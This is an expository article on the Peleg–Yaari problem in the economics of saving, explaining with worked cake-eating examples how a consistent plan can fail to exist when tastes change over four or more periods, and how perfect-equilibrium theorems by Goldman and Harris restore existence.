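# The Peleg–Yaari problem: why consistent plans may not exist when tastes change

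## Planning when tastes change: naive, committed and consistent plans

The Peleg–Yaari problem, in decision theory and the economics of saving, concerns a person who has to plan ahead knowing that their tastes will change. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, advised such a person to look for the best plan among those they will actually carry out. In 1968 Robert Pollak explained how to look for this plan by reasoning backwards from the last decision to the first. In 1973 the game theorist Bezalel Peleg and the economist Menahem Yaari showed that such a plan may not exist. Much of the later work either replaces Strotz's idea of a plan or looks for conditions under which it works.

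Tastes can change in quite ordinary ways. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) retells an example of Richard Thaler's: some people would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, but hardly anyone would rather have one apple in a year than two in a year and a day. Someone with both preferences plans to wait for the second apple, but takes the single one when the year is up. This is dynamic inconsistency, in which a plan that is best by today's preferences is no longer best by tomorrow's, even though the person has learned nothing new.

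### A cake and several selves

Strotz imagined someone with a fixed stock to consume over a stretch of time, like a man rationing fresh water on an ocean voyage. Later writers usually describe the stock as a cake. The cake has size 1, neither grows nor spoils, and can be eaten over several periods. The person as decision-maker in period 1 is called self 1, in period 2 self 2, and so on. Each self eats as much of the remaining cake as it likes and leaves the rest. Each also has its own utility function, a numerical ranking of the ways to divide the remaining cake between the present period and later ones.

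In principle these utility functions can differ in any way at all. Most applied work uses one narrow family, β–δ preferences, which Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, credit to a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Pollak. Self 1 ranks divisions of the cake by

u(c₁) + βδ u(c₂) + βδ² u(c₃) + …

where c₁ is the amount eaten in period 1 and u is the utility of eating it. The factor δ is ordinary patience: each further period of delay multiplies the weight by δ. When β is below 1, it is an extra penalty on everything that is not now. Once period 2 arrives the penalty no longer applies to it, though it still applies to period 3, and that is where the trouble starts.

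Let d(k) be the weight a self puts on utility k periods ahead, with d(0) = 1. Self 1 weighs periods 2 and 3 in the ratio d(1) to d(2), while self 2 weighs them in the ratio 1 to d(1). If the ratios differ, self 2 will want to change self 1's planned division between the two periods. The ratios agree only if d(2) = d(1)², and the same comparison further ahead gives d(3) = d(1)³ and so on, which is exponential discounting. Strotz proved this in continuous time and called exponential discounting the "harmony case". β–δ preferences violate this condition whenever β differs from 1, because self 1 values period 3 at δ times period 2, while self 2 values it at βδ times period 2.

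The theorem covers only weights that depend on delay. Strotz might look forward to champagne on 26 September because the day is close or because it is his birthday, and the weight he gives the day for being his birthday does not change as it approaches. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives the wider condition that plans stay consistent exactly when the weight a person at date t puts on date s has the form σ(s)/σ(t), for some function σ of the date alone. So a person can weight dates very unevenly and still plan consistently, provided the relative weights of any two dates stay fixed.

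### Three ways to eat the cake

Take three periods, logarithmic utility, β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Self 1 then maximises

ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

with the three amounts adding up to 1. Under log utility the best division is proportional to the weights, so self 1 wants (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

A committed agent carries out today's plan by binding the later selves to it. Strotz thought this practice was common. His examples included insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs, and he took his own academic salary in twelve monthly payments when he could have had it in nine and earned the interest. He attributed the limits of commitment to uncertainty, since people who are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities also want to keep their options open.

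A naive agent makes the same plan but does not commit later selves to it or foresee that self 2 will reconsider. Self 1 eats 1/2, leaving 1/2. Self 2 then maximises ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃. This puts twice as much weight on its own consumption as on self 3's, so it eats two thirds of the remainder, or 1/3, and leaves 1/6 for self 3. The path is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6).

A sophisticated agent foresees the change of tastes, cannot bind anyone, and plans around it, starting from the end. Self 3 will eat whatever it finds. Self 2, finding an amount w, will eat 2w/3 and leave w/3, however large or small w is. Self 1 therefore knows what becomes of any leftover 1 − c₁, and its utility from eating c₁ is

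ln c₁ + ½ ln[2(1 − c₁)/3] + ½ ln[(1 − c₁)/3] = ln c₁ + ln(1 − c₁) + a constant.

This is largest at c₁ = 1/2, and the path is again (1/2, 1/3, 1/6).

The agreement does not depend on the numbers chosen. Pollak proved that with log utility the naive and sophisticated consumption paths for a cake always coincide, as Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2021) recount in *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*. Under log utility, self 2's shares are constants that drop out of self 1's problem. An observer could not tell the two people apart by what they eat, even though the naive one is surprised in period 2.

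Foresight does change how much cake self 1 would give up to be able to commit. Self 1 gets the same utility from the committed division of a cake of size 0.971 as from the path that will actually happen with a whole cake. A sophisticated self 1 would therefore give up nearly 3 per cent of the cake to commit, while a naive self 1 would give up nothing, since it already expects (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

The example also qualifies a well-known complaint by Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1973), who wrote in *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making* that naive behaviour, looked at afterwards, "makes no sense from any point of view". Someone with unchanging tastes who always weights the three calendar periods 3 : 2 : 1 would also choose (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and stick to it. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call such a path effectively consistent and find other utility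 functions, not all of them logarithmic, that produce such paths.

In general, though, the naive and sophisticated agents save different fractions of the cake. In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) assume the utility function u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where θ measures how strongly a person dislikes uneven consumption and θ = 1 stands for logarithmic utility. They prove that, under dynamically inconsistent preferences, the sophisticated agent saves a larger fraction than the naive one exactly when θ exceeds 1. In the last two periods the fractions are equal, because there is no later disagreement to foresee. With the β and δ of the example and θ = 2, the naive self 1 eats 0.414 of the cake and the sophisticated one eats 0.411. With θ = 0.5, the naive self 1 eats less than the sophisticated one, 0.667 compared with 0.690.

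One way to see why is to treat self 2's division of the leftover, which self 1 dislikes, as spoilage. In the log example, self 1 would like an even split but knows that self 2 will divide the leftover two thirds to one third. For self 1, this is as bad as losing about 6 per cent of the leftover and splitting the rest evenly. Spoilage gives self 1 a reason to eat more now, because saving is less rewarding, and a reason to save more, because the later periods are poorer. The two effects cancel at θ = 1, and the second is stronger when θ is above 1.

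Groneck and colleagues show that θ alone determines whether foresight makes a person save more or less. The discount factors do not affect the direction, although one might expect foresight to raise saving when β is below 1 and lower it when β is above 1. This result depends on each self consuming a fixed fraction of its wealth. With risky wages or a borrowing limit, that fraction varies with wealth and the result no longer holds.

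### Pollak's correction and the recursion

Strotz advised someone who cannot commit to choose "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", which he called the strategy of consistent planning. He computed this plan incorrectly, because he let each self control a very short interval of time but held fixed both the total eaten within the interval and everything eaten outside it. Each self could then only rearrange consumption within its own interval, which left out the choice that matters, whether to eat more now and leave less for later. By his calculation, the person should behave like an exponential discounter whose discount rate equals the true one at zero delay.

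Pollak refuted this with the log case. Working backwards, he arrived at the naive path, which Encarnacion reports in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem* differs from Strotz's. For example, suppose a person gives a delay of k the weight 1/(1 + k) and has one unit of time to finish the cake. Under Strotz's formula they start eating at a rate of 1.58 cakes per unit of time, while on Pollak's path they start at 1.44. Strotz's planner starts faster because an exponential curve that matches the true discount function at the present moment falls too fast afterwards, which gives too little weight to the later part of the period.

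Pollak's procedure fixes a list of decision dates and works backward from the last. In the cake problem with periods 1 to T, self T eats everything it finds. Self T − 1, finding an amount w, knows that if it eats c, self T will eat the remaining w − c, so it picks the c between 0 and w that its own utility function ranks highest. Doing this for every possible w yields a rule, s_{T−1}(w), that gives the amount eaten for each amount found. Each earlier self takes the rules of all later selves as given and finds its own best rule in the same way, back to self 1. The result is known as a Strotz–Pollak plan. If two amounts are equally good for some self, the procedure also needs a tie-breaking rule. No ties arise in the log example, where each self has a single best amount that depends only on the period and the cake left.

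Encarnacion objected that consistent planning implicitly brings in commitment, because it confines later selves to certain continuations. The objection does not seem right, since each later self chooses the continuation it prefers when its turn comes, and the earlier self only predicts that choice.

It matters that the recursion uses rules rather than amounts. As He and Zhou point out, any list of amounts that adds up to the whole cake would pass the test, even an absurd one, if each self took the other amounts on the list as given. The budget would leave each self exactly one amount it could eat, the one on the list, so no self could improve on its part. With rules, later selves adjust when an earlier self eats more and leaves less, so each self has more than one amount to choose from.

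In game theory, a complete rule of the kind just described is called a strategy. It specifies what a self will do in every situation it might face. A Nash equilibrium among selves is a set of strategies, one for each self, such that no self gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. A perfect equilibrium also requires every self's choice to be best in the situations that the plan never reaches.

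The extra demand matters even for the small cake. Suppose self 2's strategy is to eat two thirds of the remaining cake if exactly 3/4 is left and all of it otherwise, and self 3 eats whatever it finds. Under log utility a period without cake is infinitely bad, so self 1 leaves exactly 3/4, and the path is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). No self gains by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on an empty threat. If self 1 left 1/2, self 2 would not want to eat it all, because an empty period 3 is infinitely bad for self 2 too. A perfect equilibrium rules out such threats, and when Pollak's recursion runs through to the first period, it produces a perfect equilibrium.

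This method is less certain to work than the example suggests. Self 1's problem was easy because self 2 took two thirds of any leftover, which gave self 1 a smooth utility curve with a single peak. With other utility functions, self 2 can follow a less regular rule, and self 1 has to maximise its utility given that rule. Selden and Wei note that there may be more than one sophisticated plan even when the utility functions are smooth and well behaved. A person with several best choices can still pick one of them, but there may also be no best choice. If the cake came in a finite number of crumbs, every self would choose from a finite list, which always has a best item. That guarantee is lost when the cake can be cut anywhere, so there may be no best amount for self 1 to take, given what self 2 will do with every possible leftover.

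## How a consistent plan can fail to exist

Peleg and Yaari's paper, *On the Existence of a Consistent Course of Action when Tastes are Changing*, concerns a person who can choose any amount within a range and plans for at least four periods. This person can work backwards correctly from the last period and still reach a self with no best choice. Gul and Pesendorfer give a version of Peleg and Yaari's example that needs only arithmetic.

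Unlike the log example, this one contains a tie, and the result depends on how the tie is broken. Gul and Pesendorfer let the preceding self break it. Their recursion goes from the last self to the first, and each round keeps only the remaining plans that are best for that self in every situation it might face. If self 3 is indifferent between two options, plans with either option remain after self 3's round, and self 2's round removes the ones that self 2 likes less. In a plan, a self's choice can depend on everything eaten so far and on the current menu. A menu is a set of options, each of which combines an amount to eat now with a menu for the next period.

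This rule fits Strotz's advice, since an indifferent self 3 is willing to follow either plan and self 2 can therefore count on the one that self 2 prefers. But foresight alone does not imply the rule. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) describes consistent planning as backward induction with a specific tie-breaking rule, and uses one axiom for correct foresight and another for ties.

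### A four-period problem

Let utility be linear, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Each self then values its own consumption in full and all later consumption at half. Self 1, for example, maximises

c₁ + ½(c₂ + c₃ + c₄).

Self 1 picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and eats 1 − γ. Self 2 then has two options:

- It can eat 1 and leave self 3 a choice. Self 3 either eats γ and leaves nothing for period 4, or eats nothing and leaves 1 for period 4.
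- It can eat only 0.4, in which case periods 3 and 4 get 1 each and nobody has any further choice.

The total eaten now depends on what the selves choose, so the problem is closer to choosing among investments with different returns than to dividing a cake of fixed size. Self 2's second option is like a locked savings account that pays high interest.

We work backwards from self 4, which eats whatever it gets. If self 3 has a choice, it gets γ from eating at once and ½ × 1 = 0.5 from waiting. So it eats at once if γ is above 0.5, waits if γ is below 0.5, and is indifferent if γ is 0.5.

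Self 2 gets 0.4 + ½(1 + 1) = 1.4 from the locked account, whatever γ is. Its utility from eating 1 depends on what self 3 will do:

- If γ is below 0.5, self 3 will wait, and self 2 gets 1 + ½(0 + 1) = 1.5. This beats 1.4, so self 2 eats 1.
- If γ is above 0.5, self 3 will eat at once, and self 2 gets 1 + ½γ. This is less than 1.4 for every γ below 0.8, so self 2 uses the locked account. At γ = 0.8 the two options tie, and self 1, which prefers the locked account, settles the tie that way.
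- If γ is exactly 0.5, self 2 gets 1.5 if self 3 waits and 1.25 if it eats at once. Self 2 settles self 3's tie in favour of waiting, and eats 1.

If self 1 chooses γ above 0.5, the path is (1 − γ, 0.4, 1, 1), which is worth 1 − γ + ½(2.4) = 2.2 − γ to self 1. If it chooses γ at or below 0.5, the path is (1 − γ, 1, 0, 1), which is worth 1 − γ + ½(2) = 2 − γ. In the lower range, self 1's utility is highest at γ = 0.4, where it equals 1.6. In the upper range, its utility rises toward 1.7 as γ falls toward 0.5, but at 0.5 it drops to 1.5.

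| γ | Self 3, if it has a choice | Self 2 eats | Path | Worth to self 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | waits | 1 | (0.60, 1, 0, 1) | 1.60 |
| 0.49 | waits | 1 | (0.51, 1, 0, 1) | 1.51 |
| 0.50 | waits (tie) | 1 | (0.50, 1, 0, 1) | 1.50 |
| 0.51 | eats at once | 0.4 | (0.49, 0.4, 1, 1) | 1.69 |
| 0.60 | eats at once | 0.4 | (0.40, 0.4, 1, 1) | 1.60 |
| 0.80 | eats at once | 0.4 | (0.20, 0.4, 1, 1) | 1.40 |

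Self 1 has no best choice of γ. Any γ at or below 0.5 gives self 1 at most 1.6, which is less than γ = 0.51 gives. For any γ above 0.5, self 1 would do better with the number halfway between that γ and 0.5. So there is no consistent plan.

Self 1 could sensibly pick γ = 0.501 and lose only 0.001. But the recursion is supposed to determine what self 1 does, and it gives no rule for how close to 0.5 is close enough. Gul and Pesendorfer also want to know how the person would rank whole decision problems in period 0, before any consumption. They define the value of a problem as the utility of its best consistent plan, and this problem has no such plan.

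### Where the best choice goes missing

A continuous function on a closed and bounded set of options has a maximum. Self 1's utility is a continuous function of the consumption path, so if self 1 has no best path, the set of paths it can bring about must be either unbounded or not closed.

Self 3's behaviour leaves no gap in that set. Waiting is a best option for self 3 when γ is at most 0.5, and eating at once is a best option when γ is at least 0.5, so both are best at 0.5. In general, an option that stays best for self 3 as γ approaches some value is also best at that value.

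At γ = 0.5, self 2 breaks the tie in favour of waiting, so it has no reason to use the locked account. The paths with the locked account therefore run from γ = 0.8 down towards γ = 0.5 but exclude the endpoint, (0.5, 0.4, 1, 1). That path would be worth 1.7 to self 1, more than any path self 1 can bring about.

Self 1 would have broken self 3's tie the other way, in favor of eating at once. If self 3 ate at once at γ = 0.5, self 2 would get 1.25 from eating 1 and 1.4 from the locked account, so it would use the account and self 1 would get 1.7. Self 3 is indifferent between waiting and eating at once, but waiting is worth 0.1 more to self 2, and eating at once is worth 0.2 more to self 1.

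The conflict arises because self 1 wants self 3 to be impatient because of the effect on self 2, which saves only when it expects self 3 to waste whatever self 2 leaves. If self 2 were going to eat 1 anyway, self 1 would also prefer self 3 to wait, since self 1 values periods 3 and 4 equally and waiting yields 1 instead of 0.5.

A more recent existence theorem rules out this sort of gap by assumption. In *Existence of Markov equilibrium control in discrete time*, Bayraktar and Han (2023) prove that a time-inconsistent problem with finitely many periods has an equilibrium if the objective is "inf-compact" at every step. For someone maximising utility, this means that the choices that give at least any given level of utility form a compact set, which on a line means closed and bounded. Self 1's problem fails this condition because the choices that give Self 1 a utility of at least 1.65 are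 the values of γ above 0.5 and up to 0.55, and this set isn't closed because it lacks its lower endpoint.

### Why short lists and three periods are safe

If γ had to be a multiple of 0.01, self 1 would choose 0.51 and get 1.69. On a grid of 0.001, it would choose 0.501 and get 1.699. The recursion finds a plan on any such grid. As the grid gets finer, these plans approach γ = 0.5 with self 2 using the locked account. But this limit is not a consistent plan for the continuous problem, because self 2 does not use the account at exactly γ = 0.5.

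A consistent plan also exists with three periods, but for a different reason. Self 3 is the last self, so it has no trade-off to make and eats the largest amount on its menu. Only self 2 can face a tie that matters to an earlier self, namely self 1. Self 1 settles that tie in its own favour, so any endpoint it wants remains available.

In a three-period problem, self 1 picks γ between 0.2 and 0.6 and this time eats γ. Self 2 then either eats γ and leaves nothing, or eats nothing and leaves 1 for self 3. As before, self 2 waits if γ is below 0.5, eats at once if it is above, and is indifferent at 0.5. Self 1 gets γ + 0.5 if self 2 waits and 1.5γ if self 2 eats at once. Self 1 therefore gets at most 0.9 when self 2 eats at once, but gets 1 at γ = 0.5 if self 2 waits there. Self 1 wants self 2 to wait, so under Gul and Pesendorfer's rule self 2 does, and γ = 0.5 is self 1's best choice.

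The example also shows why the recursion should not settle ties arbitrarily. If self 2 always ate at once when indifferent, self 1 would get only 0.75 at γ = 0.5 but almost 1 just below it, and so would have no best choice even with three periods. Letting the preceding self settle ties prevents this, but with four periods that self and the one before it may disagree over how to settle a tie.

### How general the failure is

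Linear utility simplifies the calculations, but a consistent plan can fail to exist without it. Gul and Pesendorfer prove a general result (Theorem 5) for a setting where consumption in each period can be any number from 0 to 1 and the person may face any compact menu. The theorem places conditions on the utility functions of the selves and of the person in period 0, who ranks decision problems but does not yet consume.

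All these functions must be continuous and strictly increasing in consumption. In addition, if two paths are the same through period t, self t must rank them as the person did in period 0. Any later change of mind therefore has to involve the trade-off between current and future consumption, as it does under β–δ preferences.

The remaining condition is Gul and Pesendorfer's local preference for commitment. It requires that, for every consumption path and every period t at least two periods before the end, there are two paths arbitrarily close to the original, and identical to it up to period t, that self t and self t + 1 rank in opposite ways. The selves therefore disagree even when very little is at stake. β–δ preferences satisfy this condition whenever u is strictly increasing and β differs from 1, so a β of 0.99 is enough.

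Under these conditions, consistent plans can exist for every problem in the setting only if there are three periods or fewer. The theorem does not require utility to be a sum of separate terms for each period, and it allows tastes to depend on past consumption.

The proof builds a problem like the four-period one from whatever preferences it starts with. The last four selves are A, B, C and D, in order. Because selves disagree even over small differences, there are two endings for the last two periods where C prefers one and B prefers the other. The proof shrinks C's favourite until C is indifferent between them, which produces the tie. It then adds a safe alternative that B ranks between the two endings and A prefers to B's favourite. In the numerical problem, this alternative is the locked account.

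Finally, A can give up a small amount ε of its consumption, which makes C strictly prefer the ending that B dislikes. If ε is positive, B expects C to choose that ending, so B takes the safe alternative, as A wants. If ε is zero, C is indifferent, so B resolves the tie in its own favor and no longer takes the safe alternative. A therefore wants ε to be positive but as small as possible, and since there is no smallest positive number, A has no best choice. The construction needs all four selves, so it does not work with three periods.

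It also needs a rich set of decision problems, as Gul and Pesendorfer point out. The theorem implies that people with such preferences could meet some problem that has no consistent plan, but not that any particular problem will lack one. For example, preferences with u(c) = √c and β = 0.5 meet every condition of the theorem. Yet in the ordinary cake problem, each self has a single best fraction of the remaining cake to eat, just as in the log example, and working backwards gives a consistent plan for any number of periods.

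The cake problem has a consistent plan because each self can divide the cake however it likes, and with a utility function of this kind its best division changes smoothly with the amount it finds. In the four-period problem, selves 2 and 3 each have only two options, and a tiny change in γ can make them switch from one to the other. Such all-or-nothing choices are not very unusual. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest thinking of menus as assets that differ in how easily they can be turned into consumption, and people often have to choose between an account they can draw on and one they cannot. However, the theorem doesn't show how often a realistic set of savings problems would include one with no consistent plan.

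### Could another tie-breaking rule help?

The four-period problem can be solved by having self 3 eat at once when it is indifferent. Self 1 then chooses γ = 0.5, self 2 uses the locked account, and the plan is consistent. But Gul and Pesendorfer argue that any rule based only on past consumption would fail in a similar way in some other problem.

A second four-period problem adds an extra self to the middle of the earlier three-period example. Self 1 picks γ between 0.2 and 0.6 and eats γ. Self 2 eats 1 and has no choice. Self 3 then chooses, as before, between eating γ at once and waiting so that self 4 gets 1. If γ is below 0.5, self 3 waits, and self 1 gets γ + ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1 + γ, which approaches 1.5 as γ rises toward 0.5. If γ is above 0.5, self 3 eats at once, and self 1 gets γ + ½(1 + γ), which is at most 1.4. If self 3 also eats at once when γ is exactly 0.5, self 1 gets only 1.25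 there and has no best choice. This time the problem has a consistent plan only if self 3 waits when γ is exactly 0.5.

At γ = 0.5 in both problems, self 1 has eaten 0.5, self 2 has eaten 1, and self 3 chooses between eating 0.5 now and leaving 1 for self 4. A rule that depends only on past consumption and the current menu must break self 3's tie the same way in both problems. If self 3 waits, the first problem has no consistent plan, and if it eats at once, the second has none. Randomizing does not help either, because any chance of eating at once keeps self 1 below 1.5 at γ = 0.5 in the second problem.

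The two situations differ only in the options self 2 had. In the first problem, self 2 turned down the locked account, which wasn't available in the second. This difference determines how self 1 would like the tie settled, although it doesn't affect self 3's own prospects.

Sources disagree about what exactly Peleg and Yaari showed to be impossible. According to *Repeated games with present biased preferences*, they defined a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium as a strategy immune to one-shot deviations, meaning no self can gain by changing its choice at a single point. Gul and Pesendorfer credit them with showing that consistent plans of the kind used here, with ties settled by the preceding self, are typically not well defined when there are four or more periods and choice is continuous. Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, locate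 the difficulty in Markov plans, where the past matters only through its effect on the current state, and use uncertainty to remove it.

At least in Gul and Pesendorfer's version of the example, requiring immunity to one-shot deviations does not by itself rule out a consistent plan. In the first problem, no self can gain by changing its choice if self 3 eats at once when indifferent and self 1 chooses γ = 0.5. A plan fails to exist only if the definition also restricts how selves settle ties or what their choices may depend on. It is unclear from the later accounts which restriction Peleg and Yaari wrote down, but this matters less than it might because, in the two problems above, a plan can fail to exist under either kind of restriction.

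It also indicates what a remedy has to allow. Gul and Pesendorfer keep the restriction and approximate the changing tastes with a model of costly self-control. Peleg and Yaari instead looked for an equilibrium among the selves in which a choice may depend on the menus that earlier selves faced as well as on what they ate. Self 3 can then treat a self 2 that turned down the locked account differently from one that never had the option.

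## Treating successive selves as players: Peleg and Yaari's equilibrium and Goldman's theorem

Peleg and Yaari treated each self as a separate player and looked for a Nash equilibrium among them. Write s₁*, s₂*, … for the strategies of self 1, self 2 and so on, and U_t for self t's utility from the path that a list of strategies produces. As He and Zhou give the definition, the list is an equilibrium if, for every self t and every other strategy s_t it might use,

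U_t(s₁*, …, s_{t−1}*, **s_t***, s_{t+1}*, …) ≥ U_t(s₁*, …, s_{t−1}*, **s_t**, s_{t+1}*, …).

He and Zhou contrast this with a condition based on Pollak's 1968 paper, in which the earlier selves may have done anything at all:

U_t(s₁, …, s_{t−1}, **s_t***, s_{t+1}*, …) ≥ U_t(s₁, …, s_{t−1}, **s_t**, s_{t+1}*, …)

for every t and every s₁, …, s_t. The first condition tests a self's choice only in the situation that the plan leads to. The second tests it after every history, so it amounts to perfect equilibrium. Any plan that meets the second condition also meets the first.

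Peleg and Yaari argued that the first definition was more desirable. He and Zhou explain that the thinking behind such definitions is that a person who starts from a known position can carry out a plan if no self wants to leave it along the way, and what that person would do elsewhere is irrelevant. They mention an investor who wants to maximise their median final wealth. Some strategies are equilibria for the wealth this investor starts with, but not for some other amounts. If the investor will never have those amounts, it is hard to see why that should count against the strategies.

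This is less convincing when an earlier self could have brought about the other situation. Self 2 may stay on the path because of what self 3 would do off it, as in the four-period problem.

### Nash and perfect equilibrium in the four-period problem

In that problem, self 1 picks γ between 0.4 and 0.8. Self 2 then either uses the locked account or eats 1. If self 2 eats 1, self 3 either eats γ at once or waits.

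Suppose self 3's strategy is to eat at once, regardless of γ. Self 2 then gets 1 + ½γ from eating 1, which is never more than the 1.4 it gets from the account, so it uses the account for every γ. Self 1 therefore gets 2.2 − γ, so it chooses γ = 0.4 and gets 1.8. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium among the selves, because neither self 1 nor self 2 can do better, and self 3 never gets to choose, so it gains nothing by changing its strategy.

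But if self 3 did get to choose at γ = 0.4, it would wait. Self 2, knowing this, would eat 1 and get 1.5, so the equilibrium depends on self 2 having a false belief about what self 3 would do.

The resulting path, (0.6, 0.4, 1, 1), is also the one self 1 would choose if it could bind the later selves. A naive self 1 would also pick γ = 0.4, expecting this path, but would be wrong about self 2. Under Peleg and Yaari's definition, self 1 therefore gets the path it would commit to, even though it cannot bind the later selves.

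The definition also allows many other equilibria. Suppose, for example, that self 2 uses the account if self 1 picks exactly γ = 0.7 and otherwise eats 1, while self 3 always eats at once. Self 1 gets 1.5 by picking 0.7 and at most 1.3 by picking anything else. Self 2 gets 1.4 from the account and 1.35 from eating 1. This too is a Nash equilibrium, and the same construction works for every γ from 0.4 to 0.8. So although Nash equilibrium solves the existence problem, it barely restricts what self 1 will do.

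Perfect equilibrium leaves open only how self 3 breaks the tie at γ = 0.5. If self 3 waits there, self 1 has no best choice, as before. If self 3 eats at once, self 1 picks γ = 0.5 and gets 1.7. So every perfect equilibrium of this problem produces the path (0.5, 0.4, 1, 1). Self 3 doesn't have to eat at once for certain, because a probability of 0.4 is enough to make self 2 willing to use the account.

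This path is also the limit of the plans that the recursion finds when γ must lie on a grid. However, Hellwig and Leininger (1986) point out in *A Note on the Relation between Discrete and Continuous Games* that a strategy in a game played in stages is a function of what has happened so far, and that even when the paths on ever finer grids converge to an equilibrium path, the strategies may have no clear relation to the equilibrium strategies of the continuous game.

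In the four-period problem, the paths on the grids converge to the equilibrium path of the continuous problem, but self 3's strategy on the grids is never the one that supports that path. On every grid that includes 0.5, self 3 waits at exactly 0.5 under Gul and Pesendorfer's rule for ties, and self 1 avoids that point by choosing the next one up. The continuous problem has no next point up, so self 3 has to eat at once at 0.5. Hellwig and Leininger settle the general questions of existence and approximation by discrete games for games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and know everything that has already happened. *Subgame perfect equilibrium in continuous games of perfect information* (Hellwig, Leininger and colleagues, 1990) gives an elementary treatment of both.

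### Goldman's theorem and why it can hold

The economist Steven Goldman showed that an equilibrium can still exist under the stronger requirement. Kodritsch (2013), in *Essays on Bargaining Theory and Welfare when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent*, credits him with pointing out in 1979 that Strotz and Pollak's consistent planning is equivalent to perfect equilibrium in a game among selves. Kodritsch also credits Goldman's *Consistent Plans* (1980) with naming the solution Strotz–Pollak equilibrium and proving that it exists in a general class of problems with finitely many periods. He presents the theorem as an answer to Peleg and Yaari's worry that even well-behaved settings might have no such equilibrium.

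The theorem is consistent with the example in the previous section because a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, as Kodritsch defines it, only has to be immune to one-shot deviations after every history. The definition does not include Gul and Pesendorfer's rule for ties, which removes the plan in the four-period problem.

In 1985, Christopher Harris proved more generally that perfect equilibria exist in continuous games of perfect information without chance moves. Games among selves usually fit this description when there is no uncertainty, utilities are continuous, and the available options form suitably closed and bounded sets. Harris's proof works backwards through the game and then forwards, and the four-period problem is small enough to do both by hand.

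Working backwards, we keep every continuation that could still be part of an equilibrium, without choosing between them yet. At γ = 0.5, self 3 could either wait or eat at once, so we keep both options. Self 2 might then get as little as 1.25 from eating 1, so it could reasonably use the account for 1.4, but it could also eat 1 if it expected self 3 to wait. We keep both of these choices too, so self 1 might get either 1.7 or 1.5 at γ = 0.5.

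Even if each γ is followed by the worst continuation for self 1, it can get as close to 1.7 as it likes by picking a γ slightly above 0.5, so it won't accept any path worth less than 1.7. One path on the list, γ = 0.5 followed by the account, is worth that much. This path was the missing endpoint under Gul and Pesendorfer's rule, but it is available here because the backward part kept both of self 3's tied options.

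The forward part then fills in the strategies. Self 1 picks 0.5, and the plan has self 2 use the account. If self 2 eats 1 instead, self 3 breaks its tie by eating at once, which is worse for self 2 but no worse for self 3. In general, a self can break ties as the plan directs if everyone has followed the plan so far, and otherwise in the way that is worst for the last self to depart from it.

This also resolves the pair of problems that no tie-breaking rule based on past consumption could resolve. In the first problem, self 3 faces its tie only if self 2 has turned down the account that the plan prescribed, so self 3 eats at once. In the second, self 2 has no choice. Self 3 faces the tie because the earlier selves have followed the plan, which prescribes that self 3 wait.

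Harris's theorem is restricted to games without chance, and a perfect equilibrium may not exist when chance is added. In *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*, Luttmer and Mariotti (2003) construct a game in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. Chance then draws a third number from a range that depends on their choices and shrinks to a single point if both choose 1. Two more players then move in turn. The game has no perfect equilibrium unless all the players can observe a shared random signal. Luttmer and Mariotti note that stochastic versions of Peleg and Yaari's and Goldman's models are games of this type, so Harris's theorem does not cover a saver with changing tastes and a risky income.

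### Dependence on history and jumps in behaviour

Perfect equilibrium can require self 3's choice to depend on options that no longer exist. In either problem alone, self 3 could ignore whether self 2 had the account and use a rule that depends only on γ. But suppose we add a self at the start who eats nothing and chooses which of the two problems the others will face. A perfect equilibrium then requires self 1 to have a best choice in both problems, so self 3 has to remember which one it is in.

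We can think of this as a person holding their past conduct against themselves, which does not seem absurd. But it is a lot to ask self 3 to punish self 2 when self 3 is exactly indifferent, and the plan would collapse if self 3 were even slightly inclined to do self 2 a favour. The general theorems do not avoid this issue. According to Hellwig and Leininger, in *Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in Games of Perfect Information*, the results available when they wrote guaranteed equilibria only in strategies that may depend on the whole history, and Markov plans need a separate argument.

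Gul and Pesendorfer accept that letting choices depend on past decision problems restores existence, but they also object that it often makes both behaviour and the person's ranking of decision problems discontinuous. Economists usually model consumption as continuous so that they can use calculus, and they lose much of that benefit if a small change in the problem makes the solution jump.

Changing the locked account easily produces such a jump. Suppose the account lets self 2 eat x instead of 0.4, with periods 3 and 4 still getting 1 each. If x is below 0.25, self 2 never uses the account, since eating 1 always gives it at least 1.25. Self 1 therefore picks γ = 0.4, and the path is (0.6, 1, 0, 1). If x is slightly above 0.25, self 2 is willing to use the account at γ = 0.5 when self 3 would eat at once, so self 1 picks γ = 0.5 and the path becomes (0.5, x, 1, 1). As x passes 0.25, self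 2's consumption falls from 1 to about 0.25 and self 3's rises from 0 to 1. A person in period 0 who weights all four periods equally would value the problem at 2.6 just below this point and at 2.75 just above it.

### Choosing among several equilibria

When x is exactly 0.25, both of these paths are perfect equilibria. If self 3 waits at γ = 0.5, self 2 eats 1 there, and self 1's best choice is 0.4. If self 3 eats at once, self 2 is indifferent and may use the account, in which case self 1 picks 0.5. Self 1 prefers the second equilibrium (1.625 against 1.6) and self 2 prefers the first (1.5 against 1.25), so they could not agree on which to adopt.

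In other problems, the selves could agree that one equilibrium is better than another. Kodritsch notes that such examples featured prominently in the case for refining the equilibrium concept, which Narayana Kocherlakota did in 1996 and Geir Asheim in 1997. If the selves are all the same person, it is odd to suppose that they would stay in one equilibrium when they could simply think of a better one.

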